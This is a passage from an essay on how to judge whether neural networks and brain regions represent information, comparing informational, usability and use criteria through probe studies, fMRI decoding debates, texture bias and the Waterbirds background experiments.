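again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves, the original activations misrepresented Z. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher can test this by pushing the activations towards "noun" and checking whether BERT now finds the sentence more acceptable. For a visual case, suppose an oddly shaped apple in a kitchen gives h1 = −1 in the second network. The score is −5 and the answer is "pear". Changing h1 to +1 brings the score to +1 and the answer to "apple", so h1 had misrepresented the fruit.

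Real experiments can only approximate these tests, because nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore treats representation as a matter of degree. Correlated properties cause a deeper problem. Suppose we accept a probe on h2 as a successful fruit probe because it is right on 95% of images from the training mix. We would then have to disturb h2 to remove the fruit information but leave it alone to preserve the background information, and no intervention can do both. Harding accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which property a layer represents. In the two-unit network, the balanced set resolves the conflict because a probe on h2 does no better than chance on it.

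### The objection from maps

Yetman agrees with much of this but rejects the misrepresentation condition. Yetman gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances do not disrupt it, whether or not it succeeds.

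Harding and Shea both want correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that success and failure depend on both the map and how the driver uses it. A driver who lines up the compass rose on the accurate Toronto map the wrong way round will get lost repeatedly, and the accurate map is part of the explanation. A driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do as well as with a perfect map if they stay on the highways. Yetman therefore sees no reason to require that something be able to misrepresent in order to count as a map.

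The point also raises a problem for Harding's use test. A third network has the same two units but computes −3·h1 + 2·h2. It gets every image wrong because h1 always outweighs h2 and pushes the score in the wrong direction. Setting h1 to zero raises accuracy on the balanced set from 0% to 50%. If we tested for use by checking only whether the output gets worse, we would conclude that this network does not use the fruit information, even though h1 determines every answer. We can avoid this problem by checking for any systematic change in the answers, for better or worse.

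The objection is less convincing against the requirement that error be possible. The third network's mistakes come from what the readout does with h1, which is always right about the fruit. Baker and colleagues call this kind of fault "misuse" and distinguish it from a state that is itself wrong. Yetman's upside-down map is another case of misuse. It shows that failure need not involve misrepresentation, but a representation might still have to be the kind of thing that could be wrong. In a footnote, Yetman argues separately against the requirement on the grounds that knowledge is a representational state and nobody can know something false.

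### Four dimensions of a neural response

Pohl and colleagues keep the statistical and causal questions apart by describing a neural response along four dimensions. In their ripe-apple experiment, the participant decides whether to eat each apple. The feature of interest, s, is ripeness, and r is the neural response that may represent it. The letter n stands for other features, such as the apple's colour, its age or the colour of its packaging. Three of the dimensions have formulas, each of which gives a value from 0 to 1:

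- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's own variability that carries information about ripeness.
- Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). This is 1 if the other features explain none of the variation that remains in the response among equally ripe apples. It falls below 1 if, say, red ripe apples produce a stronger response than green ripe ones.

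The fourth dimension, functionality, has no such formula because it is causal. The response is functional if the participant's decision to eat depends on the information about ripeness in the response.

We can compute these values for the two-unit network on its training images, with the fruit as s and the background as n.

| Unit | Sensitivity to fruit | Specificity to fruit | Invariance to background | Functional |
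|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| h2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | yes |

Unit h1 has the best possible score on every statistical measure, but the network's later processing does not use it. (The fraction in the invariance formula is 0/0 for h1 because h1 does not vary once the fruit is fixed, so the table lists it as fully invariant.)

In the apple example, a similar problem arises when activity from r spills over into a side area of the brain, r1, which plays no part in processing ripeness. r1 carries information about ripeness, and its activity correlates with the participant's choices, because r influences both r1 and the choices. It might even predict the participant's mistakes, since when r responds to an unripe apple as if it were ripe, the spillover can carry the same error. But changing r1 alone would not affect what the participant eats. Another area, r2, monitors the participant's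 own behaviour, so it can also be related to ripeness without functioning as a representation of it. Pohl and colleagues conclude that observation alone cannot completely rule out such cases, and that the strongest evidence comes from changing r directly while keeping the apple and the task the same.

### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues are more permissive. They sort researchers' uses of the word "representation" into three levels, which correspond roughly to the informational, usability and use criteria. At Level 1, carrying information is enough. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. Information can be in a usable format without being useful. For example, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form, but the texture doesn't help the rat find its way through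 and would be useful only if the rat were looking for a place to climb out. At Level 3, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour. When someone judges the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots, many parts of the brain may carry information about the directions of single dots or clusters, but only the parts that contribute to the judgement count as representing those directions at Level 3.

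The levels answer different questions, and Baker and colleagues do not rank them. Level 2 helps explain how a system could do what it does, and Level 3 how it actually does it. A Level 3 finding can leave out things that a Level 2 study would measure. For example, the frog research showed that certain activity drives the strike at prey, but did not establish the format of that activity. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the collaboration asked visitors to its poster which level they thought about representation at and which they published at. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a researcher believes that a brain area uses some information but publishes a decoding result.

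### Which consumer, which task, and when?

The use criterion alone does not settle where in a network the representation of a lion begins, and neither does the informational criterion. The pixels carry information about the lion, and the network uses it, since its answer would change without it. The pixels therefore meet the use criterion just as a late layer does. To exclude them, we have to restrict which later processing counts as the consumer. If a layer's consumer is only the next layer, or a single weighted sum, the pixels do not qualify, because that consumer cannot extract the information about the lion from them. Harding suggests something similar, using probes of limited power to find the layers where a property is easy to extract and testing for use there. Specificity and invariance also help, since pixels vary with much besides the object. In practice, the use criterion therefore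 has to be combined with the usability criterion.

Restricting the consumer to the next layer can also leave out other uses of the information. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* notes that connections in the brain often skip stages, so the next region is not the only consumer. A later stage may also use information without affecting the final answer. Baker and colleagues mention neurons that hold something in working memory that the person never needs to act on, so the memory system uses the information but behaviour doesn't show it. Harding worries that, for early layers, backup mechanisms later in the network may hide the effect of removing information that the network normally uses.

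The task matters just as much. In the second network, removing the fruit unit, h1, changes the answer only when the background does not match the fruit, which happens in 100 of the 2,000 training images and 1,000 of the 2,000 balanced ones. Measured on the training images, the unit would contribute 5 percentage points of accuracy, and on the balanced images it would contribute 50. Yetman objects to tying representation to a single task, as Harding does, because having a map of Toronto should help explain a person's trips between any two points in the city. A reasonable compromise is to say that the network uses information about the fruit if its answer depends on that information in some range of situations, and to report the range.

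Another difficulty is that use can change over time. Baker and colleagues point out that a foreign phrase memorised by its sound has little effect on what a person does until they learn the language, and then it becomes important. Under a strict use criterion, the stored phrase represented nothing before then. Training can also remove a use. Suppose a network learns to rely on a unit for stripes, and later training on another task reduces the unit's readout weight to zero. On a theory based on history, the unit can still have the function of indicating stripes, much as a disconnected fuel gauge is still a fuel gauge, but a test on the present network would find no use at all. Harding notes that such questions are hard to avoid because many modern models are trained in several stages with different objectives. Present use is the relevant kind when people ask whether a layer represents an object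 in order to explain the network's current answers.

### Influence that depends on content

A state can affect behaviour in ways unrelated to what it represents. As Yetman points out, a map of Toronto can soak up spilled milk, but a driver who uses it this way isn't using its information about streets. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction with a frog. A stroke could change how the frog strikes at prey without conveying anything about prey. But if an experimenter stimulated the right neurons and the frog struck at a worm that wasn't there, the effect would depend on what those neurons represent.

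The same applies to removing units from a network, which can disturb its output just by producing activations unlike those that normally occur. A change in the output is therefore weak evidence of use unless it is the change that would be expected if the units had the supposed content. If h1 is about fruit, switching it from its apple value to its pear value should turn "apple" answers into "pear" answers without changing the network's response to the background. An intervention that turned every answer into "teapot" would show that the unit affects the output, but not that the network uses it as information about fruit. This requirement rules out many candidates for what a unit represents, though it does not fully determine the content, as the frog dispute illustrates.

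### Swapping the readout

Defenders of the informational criterion can reply that changing the readout weight on h1 from 0 to 3 turns the original two-unit network into the second one without changing the layer's activations. Yet by the use criterion, the layer represents the fruit only after the change. It seems odd that a layer could gain content when nothing about it has changed, or lose content because someone edited weights elsewhere.

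The argument assumes that a layer's content depends only on the layer. The informational criterion already conflicts with that assumption, because how much information h2 carries about the fruit depends on the mix of images. Under the usability criterion, content also depends on the reader. Harding's observation that a single message is informative only relative to a decoding scheme implies a stronger dependence on the reader. In a computer's memory, the pattern 01000001 is the number 65 to one program and the character "A" to another, and the pattern alone does not determine which. Even the unread letter has meaning only because a community reads and writes its language.

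The version of the use criterion also affects how surprising the swap is. On Shea's account, the layer would not gain new content as soon as the readout was edited, because the edited readout has no history of learning. It would gain that content as further training stabilised the new behaviour. On a version that considers only present causes, the content changes immediately. This is less strange than it may seem, because many facts about a thing depend on other things. For example, a key stops being the key to a house when the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself is unaltered.

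The reply is right on the narrower point that the fruit's identity is available in the layer both before and after the swap, which a probe can establish. To show that the network uses this information, a researcher also has to examine or manipulate the processing after that layer. This is possible in an artificial network because every later weight is available, whereas a neuroscientist who has recorded from one brain region usually knows far less about what the rest of the brain does with that region's activity.

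## Brain-decoding studies and the case against inferring content from decodability

About fifteen years before Alain and Bengio published their probe study, neuroscientists faced the question of what a successful classifier shows. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly track the activity of nearby neurons, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The traditional analysis averages the signal over a whole region. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues instead compared patterns of activity across voxels. From these patterns they could tell when people were looking at faces, even after excluding the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that earlier studies had interpreted as a specialised module for faces.

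This method, called multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) or simply decoding, works much like probing, with voxels in place of a layer's units. It also works on recordings from individual neurons. In 2005, Hung and colleagues decoded the identity and category of objects from the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, recorded about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

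### The decoder's dictum

Such results led people to call the method names like "mind-reading", which Weiskopf describes as provocative in *What Decoding Can't Do* (2021). The results also encouraged an inference that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein named the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain* (2017): if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues found the dictum in individual studies and in reviews by people who had developed the method. For example, Kriegeskorte and Bandettini defined decoding in 2007 as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity".

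Researchers rarely spelled out why the dictum should be true, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed the argument for it:

1. If a classifier can tell two experimental conditions apart from patterns of activity, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If a pattern of activity represents something, there must be some way to decode it from the pattern, because the brain has to decode its own signals.
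3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to that role.
4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own decoding to stand in for it.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode information from a pattern, this is good evidence that the pattern represents the information.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that the brain decodes information in a way that resembles a linear classifier. Without that premise, a successful classifier would show that a region contains the information, as the retina does, but not that the information is in a format the brain could easily use.

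Someone who accepts the informational criterion doesn't need this argument, but Ritchie and colleagues use "representation" in a sense closer to the use criterion. Still, they argue that even if information completely determined what a pattern represents, we usually don't know which information the classifier is using, so their objection to the dictum isn't only that information is easy to find.

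### Why linear classifiers are greedy

Researchers already distrusted nonlinear classifiers for this purpose. In 2005, Kamitani and Tong warned that the results of nonlinear methods might reflect the analysis algorithm rather than the neurons. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers have the same fault. They call a classifier informationally greedy if it exploits any difference between the conditions that improves its score, whether or not the brain uses that difference.

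A classifier can identify pictures accurately even when these differences are very small. Suppose that a region has 1,000 voxels and that two pictures change the average signal in each voxel by only a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise. A classifier that reads one voxel will identify the picture about 52% of the time. If the noise is independent across voxels, a weighted sum of all 1,000 multiplies the difference by 1,000 but the noise by only √1,000, or about 32. The two pictures then differ by 3.2 standard deviations, and the classifier is right about 94% of the time. Real voxels share some of their noise, so combining them usually helps less. The calculation is the same whether the small differences come from neurons that distinguish the pictures or from a quirk in how the scanner samples the tissue.

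Classifiers decode edge orientation very well from fMRI recordings of the primary visual cortex (V1), for example, but when Ritchie and colleagues wrote, researchers still disagreed about why. Neurons in V1 that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, which are too fine for ordinary fMRI voxels to resolve. Some voxels might by chance contain slightly more columns that prefer one orientation than another. V1 might also respond more strongly to some orientations in certain parts of its map of the visual field. Or the edges of the striped patterns used in the experiments might produce activity that the classifier can use.

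V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum gives the right answer here. However, the classifier may decode orientation from a signal unrelated to how the rest of the brain reads V1. In a simulation by Davis and colleagues, a classifier reliably detected a signal that conventional analysis missed, although the signal was not a pattern across voxels.

### Does decoding work best where the brain does the work?

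A defender of the dictum might apply it only to the regions where decoding works best. Object category, for instance, is much easier to decode from inferior temporal cortex, which plays a large part in recognising objects, than from early visual cortex.

Motion is a counterexample to inferring content from decodability. In *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction in the Human Visual Cortex*, Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers red or green dots that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. Ritchie and colleagues report that classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy in V1 but only 65% in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. V1 also lacks columns for direction like those it has for orientation.

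Wang, Merriam and colleagues observe in *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex* (2014) that researchers commonly inferred from above-chance decoding that the underlying neurons were selective for motion. Their study identified a bias in the fMRI response to different directions that, according to Ritchie and colleagues, was present in V1, V2 and V3 but not in V5/MT+. This bias appears to explain why motion is easier to decode from an area less specialised for it than V5/MT+.

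The figures show that we cannot rank regions by decoding accuracy and conclude that the top one matters most for motion. They do not show that the brain ignores the motion information in V1, which is a major source of input to V5/MT+. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference in accuracy, because the two areas might be organised differently. They did apply the dictum to another result. They could decode from V1 which colour went with which direction, and they took this to indicate that V1 codes such combinations explicitly.

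Restricting the dictum to the best-decoding regions also suggests that poor decoding is evidence against representation. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, tested this by comparing fMRI with recordings from individual neurons in the face patches, a set of cortical areas that macaques use to recognise faces. The monkeys saw photographs of five men, according to Discover Magazine's *Single Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*. The researchers could decode the viewpoint of a face from fMRI in every patch, which matched the neuron recordings, but they could not decode whose face it was, even though neurons in the anterior patches carried that information very strongly. In one patch, called AL, the neurons carried both kinds of information, but the researchers could decode only the viewpoint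 from fMRI.

Dubois, de Berker and Tsao attribute the failure to weak clustering. If neurons that respond to the same person are scattered, each voxel combines signals from neurons that respond to different people, so its overall signal differs little from one person to the next.

Studies of human faces also show that failure to decode information from a brain region can be an unreliable sign that the information is absent. Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) found distinct patterns for individual faces in anterior inferotemporal cortex but not in the fusiform face area. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* later reported, as its title indicates, that faces could be decoded from that area too.

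The dictum is false even as a claim about strong evidence rather than proof. Evidence for a hypothesis is strong only if we would be much less likely to see it if the hypothesis were false. Suppose, for illustration, that decoding succeeds in 95% of regions that use some piece of information and in 80% of regions that contain it without using it. If we began with even odds that a region uses the information, successful decoding would raise the probability only to 54%. Greed matters because it makes decoding likely to succeed in both kinds of region.

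### Linking decoding to behaviour

Another way to defend the dictum is to require that decoding also predict what people do. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people while they judged the shapes of objects, and compared trials with correct answers to trials with mistakes. If the information in a region guides people's answers, it should be easier to decode when they answer correctly.

As Ritchie and colleagues describe the results, shape category was decodable on both correct and incorrect trials in the early areas that map the visual field. In the lateral occipital cortex, a later area, it was decodable only on correct trials, which suggests that only the information in that area was driving the answers.

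Later studies also found that the brain can carry category information without producing a correct answer. In *Fast Feature- and Category-Related Parafoveal Previewing Support Free Visual Exploration*, a classifier could identify the category of the image a person was looking at from 35 to 250 milliseconds on correct trials and from 55 to 250 milliseconds on incorrect ones. In *Neural mechanisms for the attention-mediated propagation of conceptual information in the human brain*, people saw a target image and a distractor, and their ventral visual cortex and even motor areas contained information about the categories of both.

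Ritchie and colleagues consider a link with behaviour valuable but insufficient, because the information in a region may correlate reliably with the information the brain uses without being that information. They cite an experiment in which activity in V1 predicted whether people were perceiving a visual illusion. They argue that in such cases V1 affects later processing, which determines the behaviour, so the prediction does not show that V1 itself represents what people report. This example assumes that V1 represents only simple features such as orientation, which a defender of the informational criterion would dispute, but their general point does not depend on that assumption.

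The two-unit fruit network makes the general point exact. Let us add a third unit, h3, that always has the same value as the background unit h2 but has a readout weight of 0. A probe reads one unit at a time and answers "apple" when the unit is +1. On the 2,000 training images, of which the network gets 1,900 right, the results are:

| Unit | Readout weight | Probe accuracy when the network is right | Probe accuracy when the network is wrong | Probe agrees with the network | Setting the unit to zero affects the output |
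|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (fruit) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 95% | no |
| h2 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | yes |
| h3 (copy of h2) | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | no |

A probe on h1 agrees with the network on 95% of images even though the network ignores h1, so agreement alone is weak evidence of use. Comparing right and wrong answers, as Williams, Dang and Kanwisher did, distinguishes h1 from h2. But it cannot distinguish h2 from h3, a copy that predicts every mistake but causes none. h3 is analogous to the spilled-over activity in Pohl and colleagues' ripe-apple experiment.

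We can distinguish h2 from h3 only by changing each one and observing the effect. Neuroscientists can sometimes do something similar by stimulating or silencing neurons. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* cites three studies, from 2006, 2015 and 2017, on neurons critical for perceiving faces, and a decoder could not have established that these neurons were critical.

### Distance from the decision boundary

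Ritchie and colleagues do not want researchers to give up decoding. They propose connecting the structure of the activity to behaviour through a psychological model of how people make decisions. If w is a linear classifier's list of weights and b its constant, a pattern h lies at a distance of

d = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

from the classifier's flat boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each pattern falls, but d also varies among patterns on the same side.

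In signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, an observer also decides by comparing evidence with a boundary. A natural extension of the theory predicts that people respond faster when the evidence is further from the boundary. If a brain region's activity provides that evidence, people should respond faster to pictures whose activity patterns lie further from the classifier's boundary.

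Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues tested this prediction in two studies of people sorting objects into categories, one using fMRI and the other using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that neurons produce. In both, people responded faster as distance from the boundary increased. Sha and colleagues instead asked people to rate how similar pictures of animals and objects were, and compared these ratings with the similarity of the brain's responses. The brain activity that best matched the ratings varied along a continuum from less to more animate, rather than simply separating living things from objects.

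Ritchie and colleagues argue that in such studies the information is unlikely to be in the wrong format for the brain, because the format predicts the behaviour. Predicting behaviour is a stricter test than accuracy, because if a classifier relied on a scanner artefact, there would be no particular reason to expect the pictures that people find difficult to fall close to its boundary.

However, an unused copy of the evidence would pass the test as well as the original. A common cause could also produce the result, since an unusual or partly hidden animal may produce weak signals in many regions and slow people down. The test therefore supports the usability criterion better than the use criterion. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that these studies are not enough to draw conclusions about representation.

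### Later defences and current practice

Gessell, Geib and De Brigard (2021) extend the criticism in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, which raises four conceptual challenges to inferring representation from MVPA. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, published in Philosophy of Science, Heemskerk (2025) defends the idea that content helps explain how the brain works, replying to the philosopher Frances Egan rather than to Ritchie and colleagues. Egan argues that when scientists say that cells represent faces, they are adding a helpful gloss. On her view, the explanation itself needs only the mathematical function the cells compute, how they compute it, and what their activity usually varies with.

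Heemskerk answers with a study of face cells in macaques by Chang and Tsao (2017). They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell responds according to the dot product of these 50 numbers with 50 weights of its own, the same kind of weighted sum that a linear probe computes. All the cells compute a dot product, but some mainly encode shape and others mainly appearance, so Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish the two types by content and not by function. Heemskerk replies to the objection that different weights make for different functions by arguing that the weights would be arbitrary numbers, and would explain nothing about recognising faces, unless we knew which facial features they corresponded to.

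On Heemskerk's account, the content of a state cannot go beyond what the system itself can decode, so the account does not revive the dictum. In one of Heemskerk's thought experiments, a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the neurons that receive its signal respond to every rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter can therefore read the colour from this neuron even though the rest of the system can't. Heemskerk also cites a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues in which only some of the decodable information was statistically related to behaviour.

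Chang and Tsao used linear decoding to reconstruct faces accurately from about 200 cells, and proposed that the brain also decodes faces linearly. Heemskerk accepts that the proposal needs further testing, and agrees with Ritchie and colleagues that a link with behaviour is not enough. One can therefore believe that brains have real representations and still reject the inference from decodability to content.

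Neuroscientists still rely on linear decoders. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026) uses MVPA to evaluate the "coding" of information in brain regions. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing in untrained monkeys* treats linear classifiers as simple, biologically plausible models of what later neurons compute, and applies them to monkeys' neural responses to words and made-up words. The monkeys had no training in telling the two apart, so the decoder tests what their neurons could support rather than how the animals used the information. The title accordingly calls the region only a "potential cortical precursor" of orthographic processing.

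### What changes in an artificial network

Many of the difficulties in these studies come from measuring brains. A researcher can record every unit in an artificial network exactly, and the network will normally produce the same activations for the same image. The disputes about orientation in V1 do not arise in probe studies because no voxel blends the responses of thousands of neurons, and scattered units are as easy to read as clustered ones. The explanation that Dubois, de Berker and Tsao gave for their negative result therefore does not apply to networks, although a linear probe can still miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

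The reaction-time test can't be applied directly to networks either, because an ordinary image classifier performs the same number of steps for every image and so has no slow and fast responses. A researcher could instead check whether an image's distance from a probe's boundary predicts how far the network's top score exceeds the second-highest. This test would have the same weakness as the one on brains, because a copy of the evidence that the network doesn't use would also pass.

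Like fMRI decoders, network probes can use information that the system being studied does not use. Training fits a probe's weights to the researcher's labels and does not favour the combinations of units that the network itself uses. Exact recording may make the problem worse, because without scanner noise a probe can also use differences far too small for fMRI to detect. Testing on held-out images does not prevent this, because a small difference that the network does not use can be just as reliable on new images as on old ones.

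In an artificial network, we don't need the premise about linear classifiers, because we can inspect the actual readout. At the last layer, where the score for a category is v·h + c, we can compare the probe's weights w with the readout's weights v. Moving the activations by an amount t in the direction w changes the score by t(v·w). For the probe on h1 in the original two-unit network, w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2), so the change is zero for any t. In the second network, which does use the fruit, v = (3, 2) and the change is 3t. For earlier layers, a single multiplication isn't enough because the activations pass through further nonlinear steps, but we can still change them and run the rest of the network to see whether its answer changes.

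## Probe studies of object information that classifiers ignore

Several groups have compared what a probe can read from an image classifier's layers with the classifier's output. Most of them wanted to know why classifiers fail when a familiar background, texture or colour changes, and few tried to settle what "represent" means. Their main experiments date from 2018 to 2024. In some of them the classifier doesn't use the information the probe finds, while in others it uses that information but gives more weight to another cue.

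### Colour, shape and texture before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made artificial pictures so that they could control every property. Each picture showed one shape, filled with one texture in one colour, at a random angle and position. They trained each network to name only the shape, the texture or the colour, then fitted linear probes for all three. Each of these properties had seven possible values, so a random guess would be right 14.3% of the time. The properties were uncorrelated, so keeping track of colour did not help a network trained to name shapes.

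One study probed AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after it had learned to name one of three object properties. The probes read from the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it. The property the network had learned to name was easy to decode from all three layers. The other two properties were also decodable above chance, but less accurately with each successive layer.

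Probes could decode colour and texture from a network trained to classify shape, but they could also decode both from a network with random weights. Colour was the easiest property to decode from the untrained network, followed by shape and then texture, and probes read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training made the target property easier to decode, unless its score was already at the ceiling, and generally made the other two harder to decode. The colour and texture information in the shape-trained network was therefore left over from before training.

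A second set of pictures gave the same result. Each picture showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to name either the large letter or the small ones. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing among the 23 possible letters.

Random weights preserve a lot of information because they don't tend to remove any particular kind. Muratore and colleagues explain this for brightness in VGG-16. Most of the nine weights in a small random filter often have the same sign, so the filter's output follows the brightness of the patch it covers. Training produces filters whose positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so single units lose most of the information about brightness as early as the first layer.

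The fall in probe accuracy from one AlexNet layer to the next is harder to interpret because the layers differ greatly in size. The last convolutional layer produces 9,216 numbers, while Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed each of the two fully connected layers to 29 units for these pictures. A probe on the convolutional layer therefore has far more values to use. Hermann and Lampinen left the effect of width as an open question.

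An untrained layer therefore meets the informational criterion for colour, and also the usability criterion if the reader is a linear probe. Supporters of either view can accept this, since neither criterion requires learning. However, they must also accept that AlexNet generally represents colour better before training than after it has learned to recognise shapes. This is true of the information available in the layer, but we can infer very little from it about what the trained network does.

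The use criterion doesn't automatically exclude the untrained network either, because its random later weights will generally shift the output scores when the colour changes. Shea's account would still exclude the network, because this effect serves no task.

### When decodability and use go together

Hermann and Lampinen also found a case in which a probe's success was a good sign that the network used the information. They trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits instead of pictures. The first half of each string contained an easy property, which a weighted sum can extract. The second half contained a hard property, which depends on whether certain digits match and which no weighted sum can extract. The hard property predicted the correct label 90% of the time, and they varied how well the easy one predicted it.

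When the easy property predicted the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard property, which predicted the label more reliably. Probes could decode the easy property fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode the hard property reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was relying on it. A nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units, trained on more examples, did little better.

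The difference probably arises because the easy property was already about 75% decodable before training, where chance was 50%, while the hard one was at chance. Training does little to make a hard property decodable unless that is useful for the task. The same probe score is therefore stronger evidence that a layer knows a property when the property can't be decoded from an untrained network. Object categories in photographs are usually closer to the hard property, since a linear probe on raw pixels does very badly on them.

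This reasoning supports a claim about learning more than a claim about what the network uses now. A network can learn to encode information during training and later depend on it less, or it can inherit the information from earlier training on another task. The result also comes from a five-layer network and one kind of hard property, so it may not hold for large vision models.

When two properties predicted the label equally well, the picture networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, training made shape harder to decode from two of the three layers, even though shape predicted the label perfectly. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a network will keep a property just because it would help with the task.

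### Shape in networks that answer by texture

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested classifiers on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually answered by shape, but networks trained on ImageNet usually answered by texture. One explanation was that these networks had no accessible information about shape.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, contradicted that explanation. According to Hermann and Lampinen, it showed that shape was more decodable than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Yet the network's answers favoured texture, which was harder for a linear probe to read from those layers. Ranking cues by how easily a probe can decode them would have predicted the wrong behaviour, much as ranking brain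 areas by decoding accuracy gives the wrong answer about motion.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests whether a new last layer can make a network that classifies by texture classify by shape instead. The researchers froze all the earlier layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset repainted so that texture no longer indicates the category. On images whose shape and texture indicate different categories, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the repainted images gave a share of 81.4%.

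Changing only the last layer therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. The old last layer had given shape less weight than it could have, but most of the preference for texture seems to come from earlier layers. Being able to decode shape does not mean that the last layer could easily answer by shape, which was only partly true of this network.

### Birds on the wrong background

Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a much larger effect on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which other researchers had pasted birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. The two groups with mismatched backgrounds contain only 184 and 56 images.

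Failures on such small groups barely lower average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% and an average accuracy of 98.1%, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer with one fitted on about 500 images that the network had not trained on, with equal numbers from each group. They left the earlier layers unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. The weighted average fell to 94.2% because the background had been a useful clue on the common groups.

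The new last layer is a linear probe that produces the answers in place of the original one, so its success doesn't show how much the original layer used information about the bird.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues examined the original last layer. They trained networks on images with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested them, without retraining any layer, on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain grey.

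| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

(The 73.8% and the 74.9% above come from separate training runs.) Without a misleading background, all three networks identified the birds about equally well, even the one that had never seen a bird on the wrong background and used its original readout.

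### Ignored and outweighed information

These results show that the Waterbirds classifier did not ignore the bird. A classifier that relied only on the background would score about 0% on the two mismatched groups, where the background always indicates the wrong answer, but this one scored about 75% on the worse of the two. By contrast, the readout in the two-unit fruit network gave the fruit a weight of zero, and the network got every apple in a kitchen wrong.

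We can state the difference using the network's output score. Let s(b, g) be the score for "waterbird" when the picture shows bird b on background g, with positive scores giving the answer "waterbird". The network ignores the bird if

s(b, g) = s(b′, g) for every pair of birds b and b′ and every background g.

In a given picture, the background outweighs the bird if changing the bird would change the score but the background contributes enough to determine the answer.

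Kirichenko and colleagues measured the network's scores on Waterbirds for each bird alone, each background alone and the combined picture, and found that the first two added up to approximately the third. For example, if a waterbird contributes +1 and a land background contributes −2, the total is −1 and the network classifies the picture as "landbird". On a grey background, which contributes roughly nothing, the same bird still contributes +1 and the network classifies it correctly. If the network ignored the bird, the bird would contribute 0 in both pictures.

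Neither accuracy alone nor a probe can show whether a classifier ignores the object information or uses it but gives more weight to a stronger cue. If the stronger cue contributes −2 to the correct answer's score, the classifier is wrong whether the object information contributes 0 or +1. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the scores, or finding pictures in which the stronger cue is weak or absent.

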